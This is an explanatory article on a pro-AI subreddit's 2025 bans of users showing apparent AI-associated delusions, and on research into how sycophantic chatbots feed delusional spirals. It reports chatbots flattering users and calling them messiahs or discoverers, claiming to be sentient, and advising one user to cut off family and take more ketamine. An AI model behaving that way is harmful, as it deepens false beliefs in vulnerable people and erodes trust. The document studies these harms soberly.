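# r/accelerate's 2025 bans of users showing AI-induced delusions

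## What the moderators announced and how it was reported

r/accelerate is a community on the discussion site Reddit for people who want artificial intelligence to advance as fast as possible. In spring 2025 its moderators announced that they had been quietly banning users who believed, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they had made a great discovery, created a god or become one. They put the number of bans at more than 100. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* brought the announcement to readers outside Reddit, and other outlets soon retold it, not always accurately.

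The chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train on text to continue it or answer it. A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with its users or flatters them even though this makes its answers less accurate. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) attributes sycophancy to training on human feedback, in which users tend to give good ratings to answers they find agreeable and the model learns to produce more of them.

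The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as fixed beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) adopts this definition. One odd forum post can't establish that a belief is a delusion, because someone has to present the person with contrary evidence and see how they respond, which is a clinician's job rather than a moderator's. "AI psychosis" is the popular name for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen with heavy chatbot use, but it is not a recognised psychiatric diagnosis. Most of the known cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought that "psychosis" also covers, so some people prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", as *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes.

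### A forum for people who want AI sooner

Reddit is made up of communities called subreddits, each with a name beginning "r/" and its own subject and rules. Under Reddit's content policy, some of a community's users enforce its rules as moderators, while the company's "admins" enforce sitewide rules. The moderators are volunteers, and *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of how they deal with AI-generated posts, describes work stressful enough that researchers worry about burnout. Moderators can ban an account from their own subreddit, but outsiders ordinarily cannot see whom they have banned or why, so the public has to rely on r/accelerate's moderators for the number of bans there.

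Latin Times (2025) described r/accelerate as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to more sceptical forums such as r/singularity and r/futurology. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI starts improving itself so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. Although r/singularity is named after that event, the founders of r/accelerate evidently thought that too many doubters had joined it.

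Accelerationists use "decel", short for "decelerationist", as a disparaging word for someone who wants AI development slowed, and r/accelerate's moderators ban decels. People called decels dispute the label. TodePond's *e/acc towards what?*, a critic's reply to the accelerationist movement, argues that the movement's opponents also want progress, but in a different direction. Unlike decels, the users in the 2025 announcement thought too highly of AI.

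### From a Reddit thread to a headline

Similar stories had been circulating on Reddit for some weeks. In a thread titled "ChatGPT induced psychosis" on r/ChatGPT, a subreddit about OpenAI's chatbot, a woman wrote that her partner believed ChatGPT was giving him "the answers to the universe". Other users shared stories about people close to them. On 4 May 2025, Rolling Stone published a report on the subject by Miles Klee. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, later interviewed him about the investigation.

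Klee had spoken to the woman who started the thread. In the summary that EnterpriseAM's *The dark side of AI flattery* gives of the Rolling Stone report, ChatGPT had addressed the man as "the next messiah", and he came to believe that he was God within weeks of first using the program to organise his daily schedule. Another woman told Klee that ChatGPT had given her husband of 17 years the blueprints for a teleportation device, along with "ancient archives" revealing who built the universe. Both of the moderators' types are already here, the god and the inventor. (Details wobble in transmission. The man from the Reddit thread is a partner in YourTango's *People Are Developing Delusions & 'Psychosis' From Using ChatGPT* and a husband in EnterpriseAM, which adds that his belief ruined the marriage.)

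Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* soon relayed Rolling Stone's findings on the technology site Futurism and said that ChatGPT might be driving "countless" users into such delusions. On 9 May, DailyAI's *ChatGPT Is Making People Think They’re Gods and Their Families Are Terrified* (2025) covered the r/ChatGPT thread and reported that the chatbot was giving out titles like "spark bearer". The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), a 20 May entry in a public database of AI incidents, contains an AI-generated summary of the Reddit testimonies and the Rolling Stone feature.

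Most of this evidence repeats one thread and one magazine article, and nobody had counted cases. *One flew over Latent Space*, an essay from that June in the newsletter Good Internet, complained that headlines were calling the phenomenon widespread on the basis of a Rolling Stone piece that gave no numbers and relied mostly on people commenting in the thread. r/accelerate's moderators gave a number, which probably helps explain why a notice to the members of one subreddit spread as far as it did.

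Neither Latin Times nor EnterpriseAM dates the moderators' post, but it probably appeared in late May or early June, shortly before 404 Media's article, which was probably published in the first half of June. The article describes a type of delusion that "started getting attention in early May", so it was published after that. EnterpriseAM, writing in the same week as 404 Media, refers to what Rolling Stone had reported "in May", which suggests that May was over. Good Internet mentions the bans among the events of the past weeks in an essay written two days after a New York Times report of 13 June.

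### The announcement and its count

The moderator who wrote the announcement said the team had been quietly banning "a bunch of schizoposters". This is internet slang for people who post disjointed or grandiose material; it borrows from schizophrenia and stigmatises people who have the illness. The moderator wrote that these users believed they had made "some sort of incredible discovery", or had "created a god or become a god". The moderator blamed the chatbots, writing that "LLMs today are ego-reinforcing glazing-machines that reinforce unstable and narcissistic personalities". Glazing is slang for flattery, a tendency usually called sycophancy in AI models. The moderator added that there were more "crazy people" about than anyone realised, and that AI was "rizzing them up", or charming them, "in a very unhealthy way".

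In the opening of 404 Media's article, the glazing-machine sentence ends at "personalities". Briefly's *'LLMs are ego-reinforcing glazing-machines'*, a short digest of an article in the business magazine Fast Company, has a longer version, and EnterpriseAM quotes nearly the same words. In the longer version, the machines reinforce such personalities "to convince them" of the discovery or the godhood. This adds the claim that a chatbot persuades the user as well as strengthening something already present in them. The moderator seems to have meant both.

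Later research found the same types of belief that the moderator had listed. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 reports of harm, and the researchers judged that delusions were present in 102 of them. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 18 had a religious theme and 16 concerned a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. In 47, the person believed that the AI was conscious, which is similar to believing that one has created a god. The moderators had therefore noticed a real pattern in what people were claiming, even if one objects to their wording.

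The number of bans is much harder to interpret. 404 Media reported that the moderators had already banned "over 100" people for this reason, but gave no starting date. Over six months, that would be about four bans a week. Over three weeks, it would be more than thirty a week, which would suggest a sudden surge. The announcement is consistent with either. The figure also counts accounts, and one person can open several, so the number of people banned may be lower.

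The coverage describes the banned users but gives no rule for bans that another moderator could apply and get the same result. Corgana, a reader who shared the article on Lemmy, a network of discussion boards similar to Reddit, copied out a further passage. In it, the moderator complains of posts linking to pages of "rambling pre prompt nonsense" on the code-sharing site GitHub, text that makes an LLM behave as though it were a god. If the copy is accurate, the moderators were judging people by what they posted. They had little other evidence, since they preferred not to engage with these users at all.

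Good Internet reasonably asked whether the material that got people banned was serious or trolling. YourTango describes another viral Reddit post from that spring, in which ChatGPT praised a user for giving up psychiatric medication to pursue a spiritual journey. The user was running an experiment to show how dangerous the chatbot was, but a moderator who saw only the transcript could easily have thought the user was delusional. The banned users may have included people who were joking, testing a model or writing fiction, as well as people who were gravely ill. The moderators did not report a diagnosis for any of them, so "over 100" is best read as the number of accounts whose posts struck a few volunteers as delusional.

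The moderators also said that they had seen an "uptick" in this type of user that month. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* provides some outside support. In the 86 responses that gave a date for when the harm began, the dates cluster in the second and third quarters of 2025, the period in which the announcement falls. But quarterly dates cannot confirm a rise in any one month, and people may well date a relative's trouble from about the time they first read that such trouble existed. Moderators may likewise have noticed more of these users because they had read about the problem. By late May, anyone who followed AI on Reddit had probably come across the r/ChatGPT thread, and could now see a sign of delusion in a post that would have passed for ordinary eccentricity in March. A true rise is also plausible, since OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o,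 a model behind ChatGPT, only in April. The moderators' remark is not enough to tell whether these users had become more common or only more noticeable.

### What the retellings changed

The imprecise reporting began with 404 Media's own headline, which said the subreddit was banning an "uptick" of users. This combined the article's separate statements about a total of over 100 users and a recent rise in new cases. The headline also stated as fact that the users "suffer from AI delusions", although nobody had established this.

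Latin Times, which credited 404 Media, reported that r/accelerate had banned more than 100 users "in recent weeks". This presented a running total as a recent count, suggesting a sudden outbreak without evidence that the bans hadn't built up more slowly. The article explains where r/accelerate came from, describes some of the users as speaking of "spiritual truths" and "recursive AI", and mentions OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too flattering. It also reports that the subreddit called these users "Neural Howlround" posters, after a term Seth Drake coined in a self-published paper for a chatbot that becomes fixated on its own earlier output.

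According to Briefly's summary of the Fast Company article, the moderators "have begun" banning users. 404 Media put the start earlier, reporting that they had been quietly banning users for some time before telling the members. The headline refers to "AI-induced delusions", which treats the cause as settled, but the summary below it includes the caveat that there is a "lack of proof linking AI with psychosis". Latin Times only called the evidence anecdotal and cited researchers who think people prone to psychosis may be especially vulnerable.

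EnterpriseAM strayed furthest from what the moderators had said, which was that they kept banning people who posted as if they were gods. It put the total at "well over 100" and said the banned users showed "schizophrenia-like symptoms" brought on by chatbots, a phrase it attributed to 404 Media's report. Whoever wrote it first, the phrase sounds like a clinical observation, and no clinician had made one. Someone who read only EnterpriseAM's story would believe that a large and growing number of people had developed something like schizophrenia from using ChatGPT.

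### Why a warning from enthusiasts stood out

404 Media opened its headline with the words "Pro-AI", and Latin Times said that "even this pro-AI community" now felt that such posts threatened the integrity of its space. The angle appealed because r/accelerate's moderators had good reason to keep quiet. Readers discount stories about AI driving users mad when they come from people who dislike AI, since those people have a motive to pass them on. Corgana made this argument on Lemmy, writing that the forum's members are "pretty extreme LLM devotees", so if even they notice people taking chatbots too seriously, "then you know it must be bad".

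Another reader in the same thread disagreed, replying that the moderators had merely spotted people with worse symptoms than their own and dismissed them without considering their own delusions. The criticism has some merit, though it is unkind and stretches the word "delusion" well past its definition. A forum that looks forward to the singularity has to distinguish its own large hopes from other people's claims of revelation. Users who claim to have woken a god inside ChatGPT make others with high hopes for AI look foolish. The moderators therefore had their own reasons to want these users gone, and the warning was not quite the admission against interest that headlines made it out to be.

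The moderators' enthusiasm for AI makes it hard to believe that they invented the problem. Their account is good evidence that the posts existed and were numerous enough to tire even AI enthusiasts. But the moderators are only about as reliable as sceptics on whether the posters were ill or whether a chatbot had made them ill.

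## Whether quiet bans were the right response

In the passage Corgana quoted from 404 Media's article, r/accelerate's moderator wrote that the team's policy was to "quietly ban those users and not engage with them", because "we're not qualified ...". The moderator added that these users were angrier about being banned than other people were, "because they don't understand it". They evidently found out about the bans, so "quietly" probably meant that the moderators made no announcement and refused to discuss the decision. The passage is gentler than the word "schizoposters" suggests, as the moderator called the whole topic "so sad" and expected it to get worse before it got better.

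### Reasons not to argue

The Mental Health Commission of Canada tells the public not to dismiss, minimise or argue with someone about a delusion, because the belief is very real to the person who holds it. It also warns against laughter, sarcasm and patronising remarks. Anyone who announces on a busy subreddit that they have become a god can expect replies like these, and a moderator who removes the post early spares them that. This is a better defence of the bans than the one the moderators gave, though as far as the coverage shows, they didn't offer it.

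The moderators were also right to doubt their own skill. Cottrill, Bond and colleagues (2021) note in *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis* that members of the public help people with psychosis considerably less well than they help people with other mental health problems.

The claim that "it never goes well" is harder to assess, because moderators hear mostly from banned users who write back to complain, not from those who took the ban calmly. Still, people who run other forums describe something similar. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one operator describes newcomers posting long, formal topics written with AI. Dealing with them took up a small team's time, and some posters became argumentative. A moderator of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, had written about struggling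 new users in general that feedback sometimes helps a bit but usually doesn't.

The moderators also had to keep the forum on topic. People join r/accelerate to talk about AI progress, and a volunteer who spends the evening reasoning with one user about a god the user believes they created isn't reviewing the rest of the moderation queue.

A delusional spiral usually involves one person and a chatbot, but a receptive forum would add other people who agree. *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots*, a press report from November 2025, describes believers who have found one another online. One of them insists that the "sovereign beings" he meets in chatbots do not come from prompts. When someone later suggested a separate website for people with such stories, a LessWrong moderator doubted that it would be good for them and guessed that they would reinforce each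 other's misunderstandings. This is a good reason to remove the posts, but a weaker reason to quietly ban the person, because a banned user can take the same belief to a group that welcomes it.

### What the silence cost

The moderators cited the users' anger as a reason not to engage, but it is at least as good a reason to explain the bans. People who do not understand a ban might be less angry if someone told them the reason for it. A person with a truly fixed belief might reject any explanation, but the moderators could not know how many of the banned users were like that. Explaining would also have taken little effort, since they could have pasted the same three sentences by hand a hundred times. The Discourse operator automated such messages with an AI agent that checks new members' topics for signs of AI writing, flags them, and sends a polite explanation with references to the guidelines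 and some advice.

A ban probably would not leave most of these users with only a chatbot to talk to, since one subreddit is a small part of the internet and many of them presumably had families. The risk is greater for someone who has already stopped listening to relatives. Posting on a forum may be that person's one attempt to get a reaction from other people, and the reaction they get is a ban. The chatbot remains available and will very likely give sympathetic replies.

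The word "schizoposter" was itself harmful. Most people the slang describes are imitating the symptoms of psychosis as a joke or for shock, and critics object that this treats an illness as an act. Applying the word to more than 100 banned users groups people who were joking with people who may have been in serious trouble. It may also have contributed to EnterpriseAM's phrase "schizophrenia-like symptoms". Cottrill and colleagues list self-stigma and the expectation of public stigma among the reasons people delay seeking help for psychosis, and note that patients who start treatment late tend to do worse. Learning that the moderators called them "schizoposters" gives users another reason to avoid seeing a doctor.

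The moderators also could not reliably tell who was deluded. To tell a fixed belief from a passing one, someone has to challenge it, and r/accelerate's policy was not to challenge users. LessWrong's moderators have had trouble with much easier judgements. One writer complained that they had rejected a post as LLM-written when the writer had not used an LLM, and the team has disagreed internally about whether some AI-assisted research was legitimate.

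This objection counts more against how the moderators described the bans than against the bans themselves. They presented a rule about content as a finding about people's minds. A forum can prohibit posts claiming that a chatbot has woken up, or long AI-written theories of everything, without diagnosing anyone. Such a rule would cover delusion, role-play and bad science, and a moderator could defend it in all three cases.

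Some readers thought that AI enthusiasts were disowning an extreme form of their own beliefs. Anyone can be tempted to feel superior to people who reason poorly, and in *Meet the group breaking people out of AI delusions*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one reader suspected that a comment about such people might get undue attention for that reason. If r/accelerate's members do share some of the banned users' hopes, though, they were unusually well placed to talk to them, an advantage the moderators did not use. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has awakened can dismiss a sceptic who thinks all AI is rubbish more easily than a fellow enthusiast who says that the chatbot tells everybody this.

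### LessWrong's attempt to explain

LessWrong had the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2025, a moderator who posts as Raemon reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were presenting themselves as case studies. Each claimed to have discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to an LLM, meaning roughly that something like a mind had arisen unplanned as the chatbot reflected on itself. A colleague counted an average of about 8 such posts a day over the previous month, up from less than 1 before the surge. Even at that lower rate, LessWrong would have reached r/accelerate's total in about two weeks.

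The chatbots were partly responsible for the traffic. Another user spent twenty minutes asking several of them where to post such material, and they all suggested LessWrong. Nobody seems to have checked whether they also suggest r/accelerate.

LessWrong rejected the posts but kept them in a section where anyone could read them and judge the decisions. Raemon also asked for a volunteer to write a standard article that would talk the posters out of their belief. Justis Mills wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) in response.

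Mills begins by calling chatbots "nothing short of miraculous" and promises not to be cynical or demeaning. Mills then lists experiences that the reader may have thought were unique. The chatbot picks a name for itself, often "Nova". It helps the user find a new framework for AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), which tends to involve evolution or recursion. It tells the user that they were the first to work all this out, and perhaps that they should post it on LessWrong. The list is probably the most persuasive part for someone who believes they have been singled out, because a stranger has described their private revelation in advance.

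The explanation is that learning to predict text makes an LLM very good at inferring what sort of person wrote a passage, and developers then train it to play one consistent character and to please people. Together, these let the model detect when a user would like a newly awakened AI and act like one. Mills cites a person who had entertained the idea that the chatbot was conscious "as a sort of hypothetical", asked it leading questions and got leading answers. That person had a psychotic episode lasting about a week and a half. Mills doesn't think the model is deceiving anyone and guesses that it is "mirroring a vibe".

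Mills advises people who still believe in their idea to go "cold turkey" by writing it up without any help from an LLM, in a few sentences if they can, and showing it to other people. Asking the chatbot to be brutally honest won't help, because a critic that attacks everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything. Mills ends the article by sympathising with readers whose posts LessWrong has rejected and inviting them to try again.

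In one response to the article, a new user wrote that they had named their chatbot, come to believe they were the person who would win human rights for machines, and nearly taken their own life. They thanked Mills as "the person who saved my life". The moderators, who would normally have rejected a first comment like this, allowed it and said they would make an exception for replies to this article. They also promoted the article to the site's curated selection, admitting that they had more or less commissioned it. They reasoned that few members needed the advice but most would soon know somebody who did.

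Other readers were less satisfied. One complained that the article addressed both people in the grip of a belief and people who only use LLMs to polish their prose. A researcher at the company AE Studio objected that nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. Mills replied that the claim was narrower, that AIs are almost certainly not becoming conscious because of special conversations with random users. This distinction is useful to any forum, because it lets moderators reject a claimed awakening without settling whether AI systems have experiences. Another commenter argued that a score of 100 from a model that usually gives 75 to 85 was a sign of "rare coherence", and took such scores seriously in their own work, which is nearly the mistake the article describes. In September, a companion article on LLM-assisted scientific breakthroughs followed for people who thought they had made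 a discovery rather than awakened an AI.

About eight months after the first report, Raemon wrote that the awakening posts had become much rarer, replaced by AI-assisted research that looked more plausible. This is poor evidence that the article helped, since the chatbots had also changed. Later, two newcomers in one week asked for help because Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had told them it needed to speak to its creators. Raemon still thought this was role-play but felt worse about giving these people the usual brush-off, because they seemed to be trying to do the right thing.

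LessWrong's example shows at least that a forum can refuse the posts and still explain why. A single article spared its moderators from having the same argument every day.

### What clinicians advise

"We're not qualified" is a good reason not to attempt treatment, but Mental Health First Aid, a training programme that began in 2000, is meant for people without qualifications. Its guidelines are written to help relatives, friends, colleagues and concerned members of the community encourage someone to seek professional help. Cottrill and colleagues revised the psychosis guidelines by asking two panels to rate 515 statements about how to help. One panel consisted of professionals, the other of people who had experienced psychosis or cared for someone who had. The guidelines include the 325 statements that at least 80% of each panel rated important or essential. Fifty-nine people completed all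 three rounds of rating.

Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019) advises helpers not to ignore warning signs, even unclear ones, or assume that symptoms will go away on their own. *How can I communicate with someone experiencing psychosis?*, from the New South Wales health department, recommends approaching the person privately, somewhere without distractions. It advises staff whose role doesn't include such conversations to tell a supervisor what they have seen. The Canadian commission warns against arguing and asks people to be honest.

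Much of this advice is hard to apply to an anonymous account. A moderator doesn't know the user's name or country and can't take them somewhere quiet or call a relative. Volunteer moderators have no real supervisor, though Reddit's paid administrators come close. The advice does support sending a private message that gives the true reason for removing the post and suggests the user talk to a doctor or someone they trust, without debating or diagnosing them. By this standard, the moderators were right not to argue but should also have sent such a message.

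### Peer support and the missing comparison

The moderators could also have pointed users to other people with similar troubles, although the best-known groups are a poor fit. 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups* describes subreddits for people who cannot stop talking to chatbots. Aspen Deguzman started one of them, r/Character_AI_Recovery, in 2023, and it had more than 800 members when the article appeared. People there confess to relapses and count their hours "clean", and r/ChatbotAddiction has a weekly check-up thread. Several members told 404 Media that they had turned to such groups because therapists had not taken them seriously or because they did not know where else to go. David, who founded another of the forums, said his therapist had dismissed his concerns.

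Recovery forums deal with dependence, and their members already know that something is wrong. Someone who thinks they have created a god has no reason to join one. A forum like this would be more useful to them once they start to have doubts.

Nobody appears to have compared what happens to people a forum bans silently with what happens to those who get an explanation. In a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reprinted in August, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said of AI psychosis in general that "there are just a lot of anecdotal stories", and there is even less research on how forums should respond. The first-aid guidelines rest on expert consensus because the subject is hard to study by experiment. The case for quiet bans rests on the moderators' bad experiences, and the case against them on a single grateful comment under Mills's article.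 A large forum could learn something by sending a short explanation to every second user it bans and counting the angry replies and new accounts. That would measure the moderators' workload but not whether anyone got better, because a forum usually loses track of people after banning them.

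## Whether chatbots cause the delusions or draw people already unwell

r/accelerate's moderators explained the users they were banning in two ways. The announcement blamed chatbots for reinforcing "unstable and narcissistic personalities". In the passage that Corgana copied out, the moderator regretted "how many mentally unwell people are attracted to the topic of AI". Both can be true, but they put the blame in different places. If unwell people were simply drawn to AI, most of them would have been unwell without ChatGPT.

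A moderator can't easily tell whether chatbots cause delusions or draw people who are already unwell. AI forums attract people whose delusions are about AI rather than, say, their neighbours, so the number of deluded users on r/accelerate could have risen even if the total number of deluded people had not changed.

The moderators' remarks are consistent with three claims. Chatbots may cause delusions in healthy people, worsen an existing vulnerability, or only give a new subject to delusions that would have developed anyway.

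### The best case for each claim

The case of Eugene Torres, an accountant, suggests that a chatbot can make a healthy person ill, but it is not conclusive. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, he had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine. Ketamine can cause psychotic symptoms by itself, and he was evidently taking some already. He may also have had a vulnerability that his medical record didn't show.

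The claim that chatbots worsen an existing vulnerability assumes less than the claim that they cause delusions on their own. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds more ordinary factors, such as withdrawal from other people and sleep lost because the chatbot is always available. Several causes can be present in one patient, as in the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*.

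The best evidence for the claim that chatbots have changed only the subject of delusions is historical. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) describe the 1810 case of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. They also cite Meehl's remark that nobody can have a delusion about Jesuits without having heard of Jesuits.

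But the air loom never replied to Matthews, whereas a chatbot supplies new material for the delusion and answers objections to it. *An Echo Chamber of One* considers this arguably new, even though delusions about technology are old.

### Neural howlround

The moderators also had a technical theory to draw on. Drake (2025), in *'Neural howlround' in large language models*, named a chatbot fault after the shriek a loudspeaker makes when its sound feeds back into the microphone.

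Drake, an independent researcher, talked with ChatGPT about recursion, warp theory, personhood and other topics until the conversation reached its length limit. To continue, he saved the text as files, uploaded them to a ChatGPT project and added a standing instruction to use them as source material and "build on" them. He then opened two new conversations in that project.

In one conversation, ChatGPT ignored Drake's opening question and continued discussing warp fields. It later reported a message to itself from the original conversation, which was impossible, and then began freezing until he closed the browser window. In the other, ChatGPT behaved normally until recursion came up, then related nearly everything to it. Both conversations returned to normal as soon as Drake removed the file and the instruction. He suspects the system resent the instruction with every message, giving the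 old topics more weight each time.

This is weak evidence for a new kind of fault. Drake had two conversations with the file and none without it for comparison. A chatbot told to build on a transcript about recursion is doing roughly what the user asked when it keeps talking about recursion. The paper contains no measurements of the internal weights that supposedly run away. It relies instead on ChatGPT's answers about what the episode had felt like, one of which includes the sentence "This is why your paper is brilliant." Both accounts came from the same product working from the same files, which could explain the similar wording that Drake takes as a sign that the same thing had happened in both conversations.

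The proposed cure doesn't work as printed either. It multiplies a weight W by 1 − β, which lowers the weight only if β is positive. One of the three components of β simplifies to ln(2/W − 2), which is negative whenever W is above two-thirds. Drake switches this component on when W reaches about 0.775, where it pushes the weight up.

Even if howlround were well documented, it would be a fault in a model's output, whereas a delusion is a person's belief. Drake read many pages of fixated output and treated it as a malfunction. Another user might develop delusions while using a chatbot that worked normally and changed the subject whenever asked. Latin Times reported that the subreddit's members called the people they banned "Neural Howlround" posters, which applied the name of a software bug to a state of mind.

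A sounder idea is that one strange answer makes another more likely, because an LLM writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. This can happen without runaway weights, and researchers have since looked for it in real conversations.

### How agreement becomes conviction

The sycophancy account starts with training on human ratings, which *An Echo Chamber of One* says rewards agreeable answers even when they are inaccurate. The article also cites SYCON-Bench, a test in which models typically gave in to a user's pressure within a few turns, and in which this kind of training made the problem worse.

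A user brings a hunch to a chatbot, which endorses it and adds some detail. The user takes the endorsement for a second opinion, grows more confident and comes back with a bolder version. The chatbot agrees again, partly because the conversation it is continuing is by now full of agreement, and neither the user nor the chatbot has checked anything.

A little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose a user gives a pet theory of dark matter a 1% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule tells the user how to revise those odds after each reply:

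new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the theory is right ÷ chance of agreement if it is wrong)

If a user gives a theory a 1% chance of being right and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a right theory as with a wrong one, each agreeing reply doubles the odds. The theory passes 50% at the seventh reply and reaches about 91% at the tenth, when the odds are 1,024 to 99. If the user knows that the chatbot would agree regardless, the theory stays at 1% however often the chatbot agrees. The first user multiplies correctly but is wrong to treat the praise as evidence.

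Warning people that chatbots flatter may not be enough to prevent delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* reports simulations in which even a warned user who reasons perfectly can become nearly certain of something false.

The simulated user starts out 50% confident in each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The bot receives two pieces of evidence, each pointing towards the truth 60% of the time. An impartial bot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic bot makes whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, true or not. The researchers varied how often the bot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation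 as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the wrong answer.

This almost never happened with an impartial bot. It happened half the time with a bot that was always sycophantic, because the user became certain of whichever answer they had voiced first. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. A bot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often at every setting. The extra harm therefore came from the feedback loop between the user's opinion and the bot's replies.

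The researchers then tried two remedies. Forbidding the bot to say anything false reduced the spirals but didn't end them, because the bot could still select which true statements to mention. Telling users that the bot might be sycophantic, and letting them work out how often, greatly reduced the rate of spirals. But the rate stayed higher than with an impartial bot when the bot was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time. Users had reason to listen to a bot that was sometimes honest, but they couldn't tell which replies were honest. Above that range, the flattery became obvious and the danger fell.

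Oddly, with the remedies combined, a flattering chatbot that told the truth was more dangerous to a warned user than one that lied, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

The user in these simulations has no friend, library or doctor to consult. The simulations also leave out the resistance to contrary evidence that makes a belief a delusion, since an ideal reasoner who meets good contrary evidence will change their mind, however confident they were. The model shows that sane people can become badly overconfident, but it doesn't explain why some of them then keep the belief despite such evidence. A prior vulnerability may matter most at that stage.

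Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested part of this with 557 online participants. They showed participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the hidden rule, while a chatbot supplied more examples over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two", and a bot that replies with 8, 10, 12 confirms the guess without testing it.

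Of the people who used an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule in a number puzzle, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. A version that lavishly praised participants' cleverness did no worse than the ordinary one, with 11.8% finding the rule, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the compliments. This is evidence that an ordinary chatbot can make ordinary people surer of a wrong idea, but the puzzle took only about five minutes, and the experiment did not show anyone becoming delusional.

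### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is the best source so far on what happens in serious cases. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. Many participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others.

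After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes, such as "user endorses a delusion" or "chatbot claims to be sentient". They had Google's Gemini 3 apply these to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. Gemini matched the majority of human raters on 78% of 560 sampled judgements. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots represented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and in 37.5% they ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. More than 70% of chatbot messages had at least one mark of sycophancy, but that figure should be treated with some caution because one of the marks is summarising what the user has just written, which a good therapist also does. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than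 twice as long on average. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

These percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. The 19 people volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The researchers also had no official diagnoses and no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Chatbots may tell thousands of contented users that their ideas are historic. Without those users' logs, nobody can tell whether the 19 people differed in the flattery they received or in something about themselves.

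In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the same 19 people again, testing whether a delusional message from the user or the chatbot made later delusional messages from the other more likely, beyond what the other's own earlier messages would predict. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

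Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded by half within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence overall, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would be delusional. This is a more measured version of Drake's idea, and it suggests that training away flattery would not be enough if a model kept affirming delusional claims it had made earlier in the conversation.

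At least for these users, this evidence counts against the view that chatbots are merely the subject matter of delusions, but it doesn't refute that view. Some topics keep a conversation going for hours, and a long discussion of the chatbot's soul will produce delusional messages from both user and chatbot, whichever is leading. A user sliding into mania could also drive the whole exchange. Mehta and colleagues say that only an experiment could establish the cause, and that provoking delusions to run one would be unethical.

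They also suggest how the damage might build up. Mildly delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Whether they become a clinical matter depends on how much they preoccupy and distress a person and how firmly the person believes them. A chatbot that keeps discussing such an idea all night could increase the person's preoccupation and conviction even if it didn't introduce the idea.

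### A distinct condition or a misnomer

Psychiatrists and philosophers disagree about whether "AI psychosis" is a distinct condition. Nielsen and Osler think the term lumps together people who have little in common. They rely on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. A man may be convinced that his neighbours are spying on him because he has schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and he needs different treatment in each case. Grouping patients together because their delusions mention AI is a mistake for the same reason.

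They also dislike the term "AI-induced psychosis", which they compare to "job loss psychosis". They argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis on their own, there would be many more cases, given the huge number of users.

A low rate of psychosis among users shows that chatbots are not sufficient to cause it, but leaves open whether the people affected would have stayed well without them. As Nielsen and Osler themselves point out, even substance-induced psychosis seems to require a predisposition as well as the drug. Nobody concludes from this that the drug only supplied the subject matter of the delusions.

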